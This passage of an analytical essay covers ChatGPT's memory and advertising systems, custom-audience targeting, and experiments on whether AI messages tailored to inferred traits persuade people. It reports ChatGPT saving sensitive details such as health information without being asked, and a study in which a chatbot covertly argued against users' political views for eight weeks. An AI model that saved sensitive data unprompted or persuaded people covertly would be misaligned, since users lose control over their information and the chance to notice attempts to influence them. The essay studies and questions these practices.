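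App users read a notice that the app would not download their names or anything else that identified them. In 2019 the FTC found that this was false because the app collected each user's Facebook ID. Nearly all of the people in the database were users' friends, who had not answered any questions or been asked for their consent.

The UK's Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, examined computers seized from the company and reported in October 2020 that most of its methods were well known and widely available. The Commissioner thought the models were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people they were trained on, and found that some of the company's staff doubted its public claims. The investigation found no significant involvement by the company in the campaign before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

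Neither regulator measured whether the profiles had changed anyone's vote, and the FTC's case was about deception. Cambridge Analytica had used personality profiles in Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican nomination, but its executives later conceded to the *New York Times* that the company had not used them in Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The affair is much better evidence of how easily a company could obtain people's data without their consent than of what it could do with their personality scores.

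### What ChatGPT remembers

Conversations with chatbots are a new source of text, often more candid than posts, and chatbots can store information from them. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes on details such as a user's job or the kind of answer they like, and uses them in later conversations. Users can review and delete these notes.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, mostly Europeans and Americans, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Only 84 of the notes, about 4%, followed a message asking ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest without a request that the researchers could detect.

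The researchers detected users' requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". This would miss "from now on, call me Sam", and it might count a question about a grocery store. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower, but users' requests could account for most of the notes only if the search was wrong about a great many of them.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed the histories of a very different group, 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found nearly the same share: over 95% of the notes had no request before them. The researchers searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. The users were apparently the same donors whose age, gender and country Llama tried to guess in Zaman and Garimella's experiment.

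OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But someone who never opens the settings may not know which details it has saved.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the notes by content. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 52% as containing psychological information. Both figures depend heavily on how those categories are defined. EU law counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably covers every note on a named account, so GPT-4o must have applied the definition more narrowly. "Psychological information" was a very broad category that included emotions, beliefs, knowledge, plans and preferences. It includes a note that a user is afraid of failure, especially in career decisions, but could equally include a note that someone wants to learn Spanish.

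OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o labelled 7% of the notes, roughly 140, as special category data, the kinds that EU law protects most strictly. Health was the most common kind. Only 84 notes of any kind followed a request, so if the labels are right, ChatGPT must have saved some of the sensitive ones unprompted. On a sample that people also labelled, GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time on average, so the 7% is a rough estimate.

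Most of these notes record disclosures. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% came directly from what the user had said.

Zaman and Hoque describe cases that look more like inference. They found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. In a hypothetical example, a user who mentions sleeping badly before an exam might end up with a note that they suffer from insomnia, a lasting condition they never said they had.

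Conversations contain plenty of material for such notes. In this study, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 21% of 179,057 conversations as containing personal health data and 3.6% as posing a high or extreme privacy risk. The health data included diet, exercise and sleep as well as illness. The high and extreme risk cases included stigmatized conditions and messages that gave a name or an exact location.

Both studies examined notes that ChatGPT had saved one at a time, and Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026. OpenAI has since introduced a redesigned memory called "Dreaming", in which a background process synthesizes information about the user from many conversations. The studies' percentages may not apply to the new system. It probably relies even less on the user's explicit requests, and combining many conversations gives it more opportunity to infer things the user never stated.

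### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI can use ChatGPT's memory to choose advertisements. Microsoft had earlier planned advertisements in its Copilot chatbot that would reflect the whole session and not just the latest question, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only users on the Free and Go plans see the advertisements.

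EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system selects advertisements. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses both to look for advertisements close to the conversation. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidate advertisements. This process runs separately from the model that writes the answer, and OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence answers.

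Suppose a driver asks which dashboard camera would best record the cars behind during a hook turn. The system might write the query "rear dash cam" and find advertisements from three shops. According to OpenAI's user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, it then ranks the eligible advertisements by factors including relevance and each advertiser's bid. These steps require only the driver's question and perhaps a general location and language.

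If the driver has personalisation turned on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the advertisements that the driver has clicked or hidden. It can also use ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current conversation. For example, if ChatGPT has stored the fact that the driver has a baby and mentions child seats in its answer, the system can use that answer when choosing the advertisement.

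Users who turn personalisation off still see advertisements, but only ones that fit the current conversation. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes non-personalised advertising of this kind, which depends on the topic, a rough location and the type of device, but not on memory. Temporary chats have no advertisements. Free users can also refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages and lose some features.

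### What advertisers can control and what they can see

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, not anyone's conversations, memories, name or email address. Advertisers also can't see which queries matched their advertisements. Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that the system writes those queries itself and that OpenAI has no plans to report individual prompts.

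Advertisers have some say in who sees an advertisement. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that 404 Media, a technology news site, bought two advertisements in ChatGPT to find out how much. Both warned users that OpenAI pays people to read their chats. OpenAI asked on its form for "context hints", a description of the conversations in which the product might be relevant. 404 Media described people who were asking about privacy, AI and current technology.

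OpenAI tells advertisers that these hints guide the matching but are not strict rules. An advertiser could presumably describe a kind of person, such as "people who worry a lot", instead of a topic. The 404 Media test doesn't show whether the system would act on such a hint, because the site described its audience by what people were asking about.

Advertisers can also upload lists of people, which OpenAI calls custom audiences. A list can contain email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers of Android phones, and OpenAI matches these to ChatGPT accounts. The advertiser can then show its ad only to the people on the list, exclude them, or raise or lower its bid for them by a factor of up to ten.

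OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires a list to match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target it, which guards against targeting very small groups. The minimum still applies after exclusions, so an advertiser can't include a list of 25,000 people, exclude all but one, and advertise to the person who remains. OpenAI also deletes the uploaded file, usually within 24 hours, and doesn't show the advertiser which people matched.

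Custom audiences make trait targeting possible even if OpenAI doesn't infer any traits itself. A company could infer from people's public posts that 100,000 of them are impulsive, find their email addresses and upload the list. OpenAI has eligibility and data-use requirements for such lists, but a list of email addresses looks the same whether it came from a shop's loyalty scheme or a personality model. There is no public evidence that anyone has targeted people this way in ChatGPT. The people on the list would be unlikely to find out, since they would see only an advertisement for, say, trainers.

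Information may also flow the other way. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, reports that StackAdapt, an advertising technology company, offers to show people who saw an ad in ChatGPT more ads on internet-connected televisions and websites. StackAdapt doesn't explain how it matches the viewers. If the service works as described, an advertiser could learn something about viewers without reading their chats. For example, a publisher that advertised a retirement guide in ChatGPT and then reached the same viewers on television would have an audience of people who were probably near retirement age.

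Clicking an advertisement has a similar effect. The person arrives at the advertiser's site, and the advertiser knows what kind of conversation it asked OpenAI to find. OpenAI also offers advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code that reports what visitors do on the site after a click.

### Sensitive conversations, politics and minors

When OpenAI announced the test, it ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*). In April 2026, it stopped automatically blocking advertisements from conversations that involve medical, legal or financial advice. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) still excludes advertisements from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also excludes them from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness,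 relationship distress, unstable housing, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

Someone who asks for a cheap recipe and mentions in passing that they lost their job last month may still see an ad, depending on how a classifier labels the message. To avoid showing people ads at vulnerable moments, OpenAI has to infer who is vulnerable, so its rule depends on software analyzing private conversations.

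The rules also cover only the conversation in which an advertisement appears. OpenAI doesn't say in its advertising policies or on its help page whether information from a conversation about health can influence an advertisement in a later conversation about shoes. This is at least possible if a user has personalisation and memory turned on, because ChatGPT sometimes saves health information.

Political campaigns can't currently use this route, because OpenAI bans advertisements for or against candidates, parties, policies and contested social causes. It also bans advertisements from government bodies. It allows some health, financial and legal advertisers in the United States once they are approved or prove they have a licence, but bans debt settlement and credit repair services altogether. The rules change often. In August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads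 In ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't allow advertisements for legal services, and OpenAI began allowing them in the United States the same month.

OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18, using both the age on the account and its age prediction system. The clearest documented use of an inferred trait in ChatGPT's advertising is therefore to withhold advertisements. A teenager the system misses can see advertisements like any adult on the Free plan.

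### Matching the topic and matching the trait

A system can match advertisements to the topic of a conversation without a profile of the user, for example by showing a mattress advertisement beside a question about mattresses. Trait inference makes it possible to target the user's traits as well. The system could infer from months of conversations that the user is anxious, and then choose the mattress company that promises "peace of mind".

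Outside measurements support the claim that ChatGPT matches advertisements to the topic of a prompt. The marketing software company SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in July 2026, and about 26% of them produced an advertisement. Search Engine Journal reports that 14% of the advertisements were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to a random one, compared with about half if the system had ignored the topic. The match was much looser for some subjects, such as news and politics, where the figure was 54%, about what chance would produce.

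Interests fall somewhere between topics and traits. A liking for hiking can last for decades, but it is much less intimate than a personality score. OpenAI stated in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) that ads can reflect users' "broader interests and preferences" where the country and the user's settings allow it.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. It began notifying users of the change in October 2025. The change initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users can't opt out while still using the assistant. Meta says it won't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation,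 politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to select advertisements.

The companies' own descriptions are stronger evidence of targeting from past conversations than anything an outsider has measured. Neither company has said that it uses chats to infer users' personality, income or religion for advertising, and no public test has found that they do. That is not very reassuring, since few people have looked. A fairly simple direct test would be to set up accounts with different histories, some full of worries and others cheerful, ask the same question about mattresses from each, and compare the advertisements.

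Even such a test wouldn't settle everything, because the topic of a question can indicate a trait. Anyone who asks how to claim a first pension payment is probably in their sixties. An advertisement matched to this question will reach mostly people of about that age, even though the system has inferred nothing about them. Turning off personalisation doesn't prevent this, because the question already indicates the trait.

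## Whether fitting a message to an inferred trait changes minds

Debates about AI and persuasion often conflate three claims: that messages written by AI persuade people, that a message tailored to its reader persuades better than a good message sent to everybody, and that tailoring still helps when a program has inferred the reader's trait from their writing. The third claim is the strongest, and anyone who plans to profile people from their posts is relying on it.

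Each claim needs a different experiment. For example, the Victorian candidate has two advertisements about hook turns, one for anxious readers and one for extraverts. To test whether AI persuades, the candidate could compare voters who read an AI-written advertisement with voters who read nothing. To test whether tailoring helps, the candidate would have to compare showing each voter the matching advertisement with showing everyone the best single one. To test whether tailoring works with inferred traits, the candidate would also have to choose each voter's advertisement based on their posts, not a questionnaire.

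Many researchers compare a fitting message with a misfitting one rather than a neutral one, which can make tailoring look better than it is. Suppose anxious voters respond 2 points better to an advertisement about danger than to a neutral one, and 2 points worse to one about thrills. Comparing the danger and thrills advertisements would show a difference of 4 points, but a candidate who replaced the neutral advertisement with the one about danger would gain only 2.

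### AI messages that everybody gets

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in all. The LLMs persuaded about as well as people did, with an average advantage of 0.02 standard deviations (margin of error −0.05 to 0.09). Only one of the seven studies gave the model personal information about the reader, so the result doesn't show whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models are much more capable and may well persuade better than most people.

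An advertiser can also use AI to improve an advertisement without knowing anything about the audience. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 Americans two advertisements for an invented phone, one made by people and one by AI, and 59.1% preferred the AI's. Its advantage was largest when the advertisements appealed to expert authority and almost disappeared when they claimed that stocks were limited. People who prefer an advertisement won't necessarily buy the phone. Still, to be worthwhile, tailoring has to work better than a good untailored advertisement written by AI, which costs almost nothing to write and needs no profiles.

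### Purchases on Facebook

The most favourable evidence for tailoring comes from real purchases. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues advertised a British beauty shop to women on Facebook for a week. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used the My Personality data to find pages typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and of introverts, such as "Stargate". People in each group saw advertisements designed either for extraverts or for introverts.

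The 1.58 million women who saw fitting advertisements made 238 purchases, and the 1.55 million who saw misfitting ones made 152. Women who saw a fitting advertisement were therefore 1.54 times as likely to buy, a difference of about five purchases per 100,000 women. Both groups had a click rate of 0.33%, so the whole difference arose after the click. That is slightly puzzling, because the shop's website was presumably the same for everyone.

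The published figures also allow a comparison with the best single advertisement.

| Audience | Introverts' ad: purchases per 100,000 | Extraverts' ad: purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, tailoring would bring in 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women, and showing everybody the introverts' advertisement would bring in 13.6. By this comparison, the gain from tailoring shrinks from 54% to about 11%, and the smaller gain depends on a difference among the extraverts (117 purchases against 90) that could be chance. The shop would have had to try both advertisements to know which was better, but advertisers do that routinely.

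Matz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a crossword app and the trait of openness, reaching 84,176 people. Those who saw an advertisement matched to their level of openness were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. The effect came entirely from people low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed it after the matched advertisement and 0.41% after the other. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after the advertisement meant for them (0.48%) than after the one for less open people (0.53%). The advertisement for less open people did at least as well as the other with both audiences, so the company could have shown it to everyone without losing installs.

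Another experiment did include a generic advertisement. A company was promoting a puzzle game to players of similar games, whose likes suggested that they were introverted on average. Its usual advertisement began "Ready? FIRE!" Matz and colleagues wrote a quieter one, with the line "Phew! Hard day?" and a suggestion to wind down with a puzzle. Of the people reached, 0.32% installed the game after the usual advertisement and 0.37% after the quieter one. Because only this audience saw the advertisements, the quieter one may have been better for anybody, though the researchers report further analyses that count against this.

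### Who saw which advertisement

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software decides who within that audience sees the advertisement, and it shows it more to people who seem likely to respond. Suppose two advertisements go to the women who liked "Stargate". If older women click on the first advertisement more often early on, the software may show it to more older women and show the second mostly to younger women. If the first then sells more, the reason could be its wording or the age of the women who saw it.

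The crossword experiment shows a hint of this. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the advertisement matched to that trait and 8,926 saw the other. Random assignment with equal chances would have produced groups of about the same size.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because software that simply found keen shoppers would have raised sales in all four groups of the beauty experiment. To explain the results, it would have had to find better customers specifically when the advertisement matched the audience. The software could have done this, since it selects viewers separately for each advertisement.

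The problem still affects advertising tests. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises advertisers to state in their reports that such tests compare "different mixes of users optimized for each ad separately". But Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, found in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) that advertisers can reduce the uneven delivery enough to compare advertisements meaningfully. Their methods may help with new experiments but can't show which users saw which advertisement in 2017.

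Even if the purchases were entirely due to tailoring, they are not evidence about writing, because Matz and colleagues inferred each person's trait from a single like. They argue, plausibly, that a fuller profile would have worked better, but they had also picked the likes that indicated the most extreme personalities. Shumanov, Cooper and Ewing (2021) used an algorithm to infer the personalities of 35,264 bank customers from what they call contextual data, and similarly found that matching helped with most personality types.

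### Advertisements matched to questionnaire scores

In most other experiments on personality, participants supply the trait by answering a questionnaire, and the outcome is their opinion of an advertisement.

Sandra Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the messages in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, which reports four studies with 1,788 participants. In one study, participants read different advertisements for an iPhone and said how much they would pay for it. When the advertisement was written for extraverts, participants offered $33 more for each standard deviation they were higher in extraversion. The equivalent for openness was $19, which could be due to chance. Nobody had to pay, which probably led participants to name prices more freely.

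Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured a similar effect for politics. In two studies, with 440 and 804 British participants, people read ten real political advertisements from Facebook, rated how persuasive each one was from 1 to 5, and completed a questionnaire on openness. A language model had scored each advertisement by how much it should appeal to open people. The researchers then calculated the mismatch between a person and an advertisement:

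mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(advertisement's openness)|

Here *z* is a score in standard deviations from the average. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other. In two more studies, with about 800 people each, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements to suit people high or low in openness. The effect was smaller, at 0.01 points for GPT-3, which could be due to chance, and 0.03 for ChatGPT.

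Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they matter at scale. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But the simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating of an advertisement crosses the midpoint of the scale, even if it rises only from 2.99 to 3.01. They cite an analysis in which such ratings correlate at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings do carry some information about persuasion. In a follow-up on the same trait, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, advertisements matched to that trait kept an advantage even after the researchers warned people about them.

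Whether a match helps also seems to depend on the trait. In an earlier experiment with 400 people, Meguellati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for open or neurotic readers. Open readers rated their likelihood of buying at 4.14 out of 5 after reading the advertisement meant for them, compared with 3.69 for less open readers. Neurotic readers gave theirs a lower rating than less neurotic readers did, 3.77 compared with 4.15, though that difference could be chance. Neurotic readers may dislike an advertisement that reminds them of their worries.

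People's existing opinions complicate matching further. In *Is Personality Key*, 368 people read a political statement that they either agreed or disagreed with, written in extraverted or introverted language. The introverted wording made those who disagreed more willing to vote for the politician. A campaign that matched its wording to personality scores would have sent the extraverts in that group the extraverted version, which was less effective for the group overall.

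### Arguments tailored to age, politics and other facts

Messages can also be tailored to traits other than personality. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts the participant had supplied, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who lacked them.

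The 81.2% is an increase in the odds of persuading someone, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. If a human opponent succeeds half the time, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, a 64.4% chance. If the human succeeds a fifth of the time, the same increase in odds raises the chance from 20% to 31%.

The comparison also changes two things at once, replacing a human persuader with an AI and giving it the data. GPT-4 without the data did not do significantly better than people, which suggests that the data helped. But each comparison involved only about 300 participants, and the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may still be due to chance.

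Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested the effect of using personal data on its own in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 participants about their demographics and politics, then had GPT-4 write each person a message on a political issue, with or without using those answers. The tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring makes messages less persuasive, but it does suggest that a large benefit is very unlikely for short messages of this kind.

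Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then ran a far larger test of conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Using personal data to tailor the conversation moved opinion by less than one additional percentage point on average. Methods that need no personal data could add more. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. If a conversation would otherwise move opinion by 10 points, those gains would be about 5 and 3 points.

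In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment included no untailored GPT-4 texts, so it can't isolate the effect of the profiles. Its groups of about 170 people were also too small to detect an effect much below a fifth of a standard deviation, because the researchers had chosen the sample size by assuming an effect as large as the one in the GPT-4 debates. A small Llama model that they trained first on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments was 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than the same model with only the conspiracy training. This is consistent with the larger study's finding that training matters more than profiles.

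### Real donations, and the cost of a bad fit

Few of these studies include a fitting message, a generic one and a misfitting one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) included all three. Participants had a real ten-cent bonus that they could keep or divide among six cancer charities after reading a short post about each. They had stated their age, gender, politics and religiosity in advance. The misfitting posts targeted someone with roughly opposite traits, so an older religious conservative man would read an appeal aimed at a young non-religious liberal woman.

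In the first experiment, with 658 people, the fitting posts raised more than the misfitting ones but no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the fitting posts each received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for the generic posts and 11.0% for the misfitting ones. Tailoring therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than a generic message did.

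The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why tailoring worked only in the second. The human-written posts changed, however, because in the second experiment ordinary Americans wrote appeals for people like themselves, with a chance to win $10. This may have made their tailoring more convincing. The difference in results could also be due to chance.

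The participants' ratings suggest a different balance between gains and losses. In the second experiment, people rated the AI's fitting posts at 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts at 4.94 and its misfitting posts at 4.55. By this measure, correctly tailored posts were no more persuasive than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts were clearly less persuasive. A real profiler would usually get one or two facts wrong rather than all four, so the drop would probably be smaller.

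### Traits inferred from the reader's own text

Very few experiments infer a trait from people's writing and then test whether a message fitted to that trait persuades them. In *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022), Brahim Zarouali and colleagues ran two experiments in which an algorithm estimated participants' extraversion from their text. They then showed participants a political advertisement that did or didn't fit the estimate, using emotionally charged advertisements in the second experiment. People found the fitting advertisements more persuasive than the misfitting ones, but this doesn't establish an advantage over a generic advertisement.

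*Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (2024) is a more revealing test because it compared inferred and supplied traits in the same experiment. It measured whether its 280 participants were "thinking" or "feeling" types, a distinction from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, using both a questionnaire and an algorithm. Zarouali and Dobber (2021) describe a project of the same name in which the algorithm analysed people's Twitter posts. The experiment used a rational and an emotional version of a political advertisement. People responded better, in their attitude to the party and their intention to vote for it, when the advertisement fitted their type as measured by the questionnaire, but fitting it to the type inferred by the algorithm made no significant difference.

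The obvious explanation for the null result is that the algorithm put too many people in the wrong group. If it was right for 60% of people, 40% of those meant to see a fitting advertisement would have seen a misfitting one, and vice versa. The measured difference between the two kinds of advertisement would then shrink to a fifth of its true size. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people, which here would mean 7,000. A null result is therefore likely even if tailoring works, and a campaign using such an algorithm would gain correspondingly little.

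The questionnaire may also exaggerate the effect. Someone who likes to think of themselves as warm may tick "feeling" and praise an emotional advertisement for the same reason, whatever their actual personality. Using an algorithm to infer the trait from old posts avoids this bias.

By the same reasoning, the success of the 2022 experiments is a little surprising. The matching effect may have been large, or the algorithm unusually accurate. People who write in a lively way may also simply prefer lively advertisements. In that case, an algorithm could match advertisements to their style while misjudging their personality, and be just as useful to a campaign.

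A chatbot can also adjust its approach during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and secretly gave it their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals, compared with 12 of 46 without them. Heart rate and pupil size are signs of passing states, not traits, and the sample is tiny. Whenever the chatbot had the signals, it also received extra instructions to judge the person's state and choose a tone, so the instructions may explain part of the difference.

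The table sorts the main tests of tailoring by the source of the trait and the comparison message. "Supplied" means participants gave the information themselves.

| Experiment | Trait | Compared with | Result of a good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty shop | Inferred from a like | Misfitting ad | 1.54 times the purchases |
| Matz and colleagues, puzzle game | Inferred from likes | Usual ad | 1.15 times the installs |
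| Simchon and colleagues | Supplied | Worse-fitting ads | 0.01 to 0.08 points out of 5 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Supplied | Generic message | No significant gain |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Supplied | Generic conversation | Under 1 percentage point |
| Caffier and colleagues | Supplied | Generic post | No gain, then 2.6% of the bonus |
| Zarouali and colleagues, 2022 | Inferred from text | Misfitting ad | More persuasive |
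| Follow-up, 2024 | Inferred from text | Misfitting ad | No significant gain |

No experiment cited here compares a message fitted to a trait inferred from text with a good generic message, the comparison that matters most to a campaign deciding whether to profile people.

### From a classification to an effect

Until someone runs that experiment, a calculation with assumed numbers gives some idea of the likely effect. Suppose a generic advertisement persuades a certain percentage of its readers. A fitting version persuades 2 percentage points more, and a misfitting version 2 points fewer. A program sorts people into two groups and is right for 60% of them, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.3 implies. The average gain is

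0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points

More generally, if the program is right for a share *p* of people, a fit gains *g* points and a misfit loses *l*, then

average gain = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

Tailoring beats the generic advertisement only if *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). The program must be right more than half the time if a misfit loses as much as a fit gains, and more than two-thirds of the time if a misfit loses twice as much. The next table keeps the gain from a fit at 2 points and varies the rest.

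| Right classifications | Misfit loses nothing | Misfit loses 2 points | Misfit loses 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1.08 | 0.16 | −0.76 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 65% | 1.30 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 76% | 1.52 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The donation experiments don't settle which column is realistic. Donations in the second experiment resemble the column where a mismatched message loses nothing. The ratings of the AI's posts were less favorable to tailoring than any column, because matching a post to the reader's trait didn't raise its rating.

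For one person, a gain of 0.4 points is very small, because it means a 1 in 250 chance that tailoring changes whether they are persuaded. There is also a 40% chance that they get a version that suits them worse than the generic one.

At the same rates, if the campaign reaches ten million people, six million get the fitting version, which persuades 120,000 more of them than the generic one would have. Four million get the misfitting version, which persuades 80,000 fewer. The net gain is 40,000 people. If all of them switched their vote from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 80,000 votes, enough to decide a very close election. But the campaign would have to reach all ten million, and its opponent could do the same. The campaign could also gain the same 40,000 people by writing a generic advertisement that persuades 0.4 percentage points more of the audience.

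The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats all mistakes alike. Programs mostly misclassify people near the middle, for whom the choice of version matters least. If the benefit of a matched message rises in proportion to a person's distance from the middle, and averages 2 percentage points under perfect classification, the average gain is 2 × *r*. At a correlation of 0.31, the gain is 0.62 points, or 62,000 people in ten million.

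The campaign could also tailor only to people with the most extreme inferred scores, as Matz and colleagues did with likes. Under the same assumptions, tailoring to the top and bottom tenths gives a gain of about 1.4 points per person. That is more than twice as much for each advertisement, but these groups include only two million people, so the total falls to about 27,000.

### What short experiments leave out

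Most of these experiments measured the effect of one message or conversation straight afterwards. Real campaigns repeat their messages for months, and small effects could accumulate or fade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide rare evidence on this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

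The result counts against the idea that hidden, repeated influence is especially powerful. But the study didn't test personality matching, and it covered only one policy, which may not have come up often in people's chats. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might be more persuasive, but users would also be more likely to notice the attempt.

Participants in experiments also have to read the message. In the beauty campaign, about one woman in 300 clicked on the advertisement and one in 8,000 bought something. Tailoring might help an advertisement get noticed, which an experiment can't detect if everyone has to read it. Or it might make no difference to people who scroll past everything.

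Few of these studies measure sales or votes. A company that sells phones has little use for a finding that extraverts say they would pay $33 more. It already has records of who clicked and who bought, and the advertising platform can use these to find similar people without estimating anybody's personality. The software that spoiled the random assignment on Facebook did this. A personality score helps an advertiser only if it improves on that software, and the experiments above don't measure whether it does.

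Averages can also hide harm to a few people. A gain of 0.4 points could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to buy, or that 4% of people became 10 points more likely and the rest didn't change. The difference hardly matters for a crossword app. It matters more for the online casinos that Matz and colleagues mention, which could target people with traits linked to problem gambling. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment on gamblers with real losses. Most researchers recruit paid volunteers from survey sites and sell them harmless things, so their results provide very little evidence about someone in debt who sees a loan advertisement late at night.

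## Why consent matters, and what counts as manipulation

A lender picks out people whose posts suggest poor self-control and shows them an advertisement for a loan. One person scrolls past it. This person has lost no money and will probably never learn why the advertisement appeared, but could still reasonably object to what the lender did. The objection doesn't depend on how well the advertisement works, so it holds even if tailored messages have small effects.

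The objection has four premises.

1. The inference creates information about the person that they did not give.
2. They could not reasonably have foreseen it when they wrote the text.
3. Someone uses it to influence them in a way they would not expect or accept.
4. Using an inference in this way wrongs the person, even if the influence fails.

If the first three premises are true of a case and the fourth is true in general, the profiler has wronged the person. Consent matters because it can make the second and third premises false. Someone who knows about a use and freely agrees to it has foreseen and accepted it.

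### Whether public text gives away what it implies

An obvious reply to the first premise is that the writer made the text public. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that people have a right that others not look at a picture they own, but give up that right if they show it to people or even absent-mindedly leave it where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that the same logic seems to cover inferences. If the picture shows you at school, a viewer might work out which school it was and how happy you were there, and you could not complain about that either.

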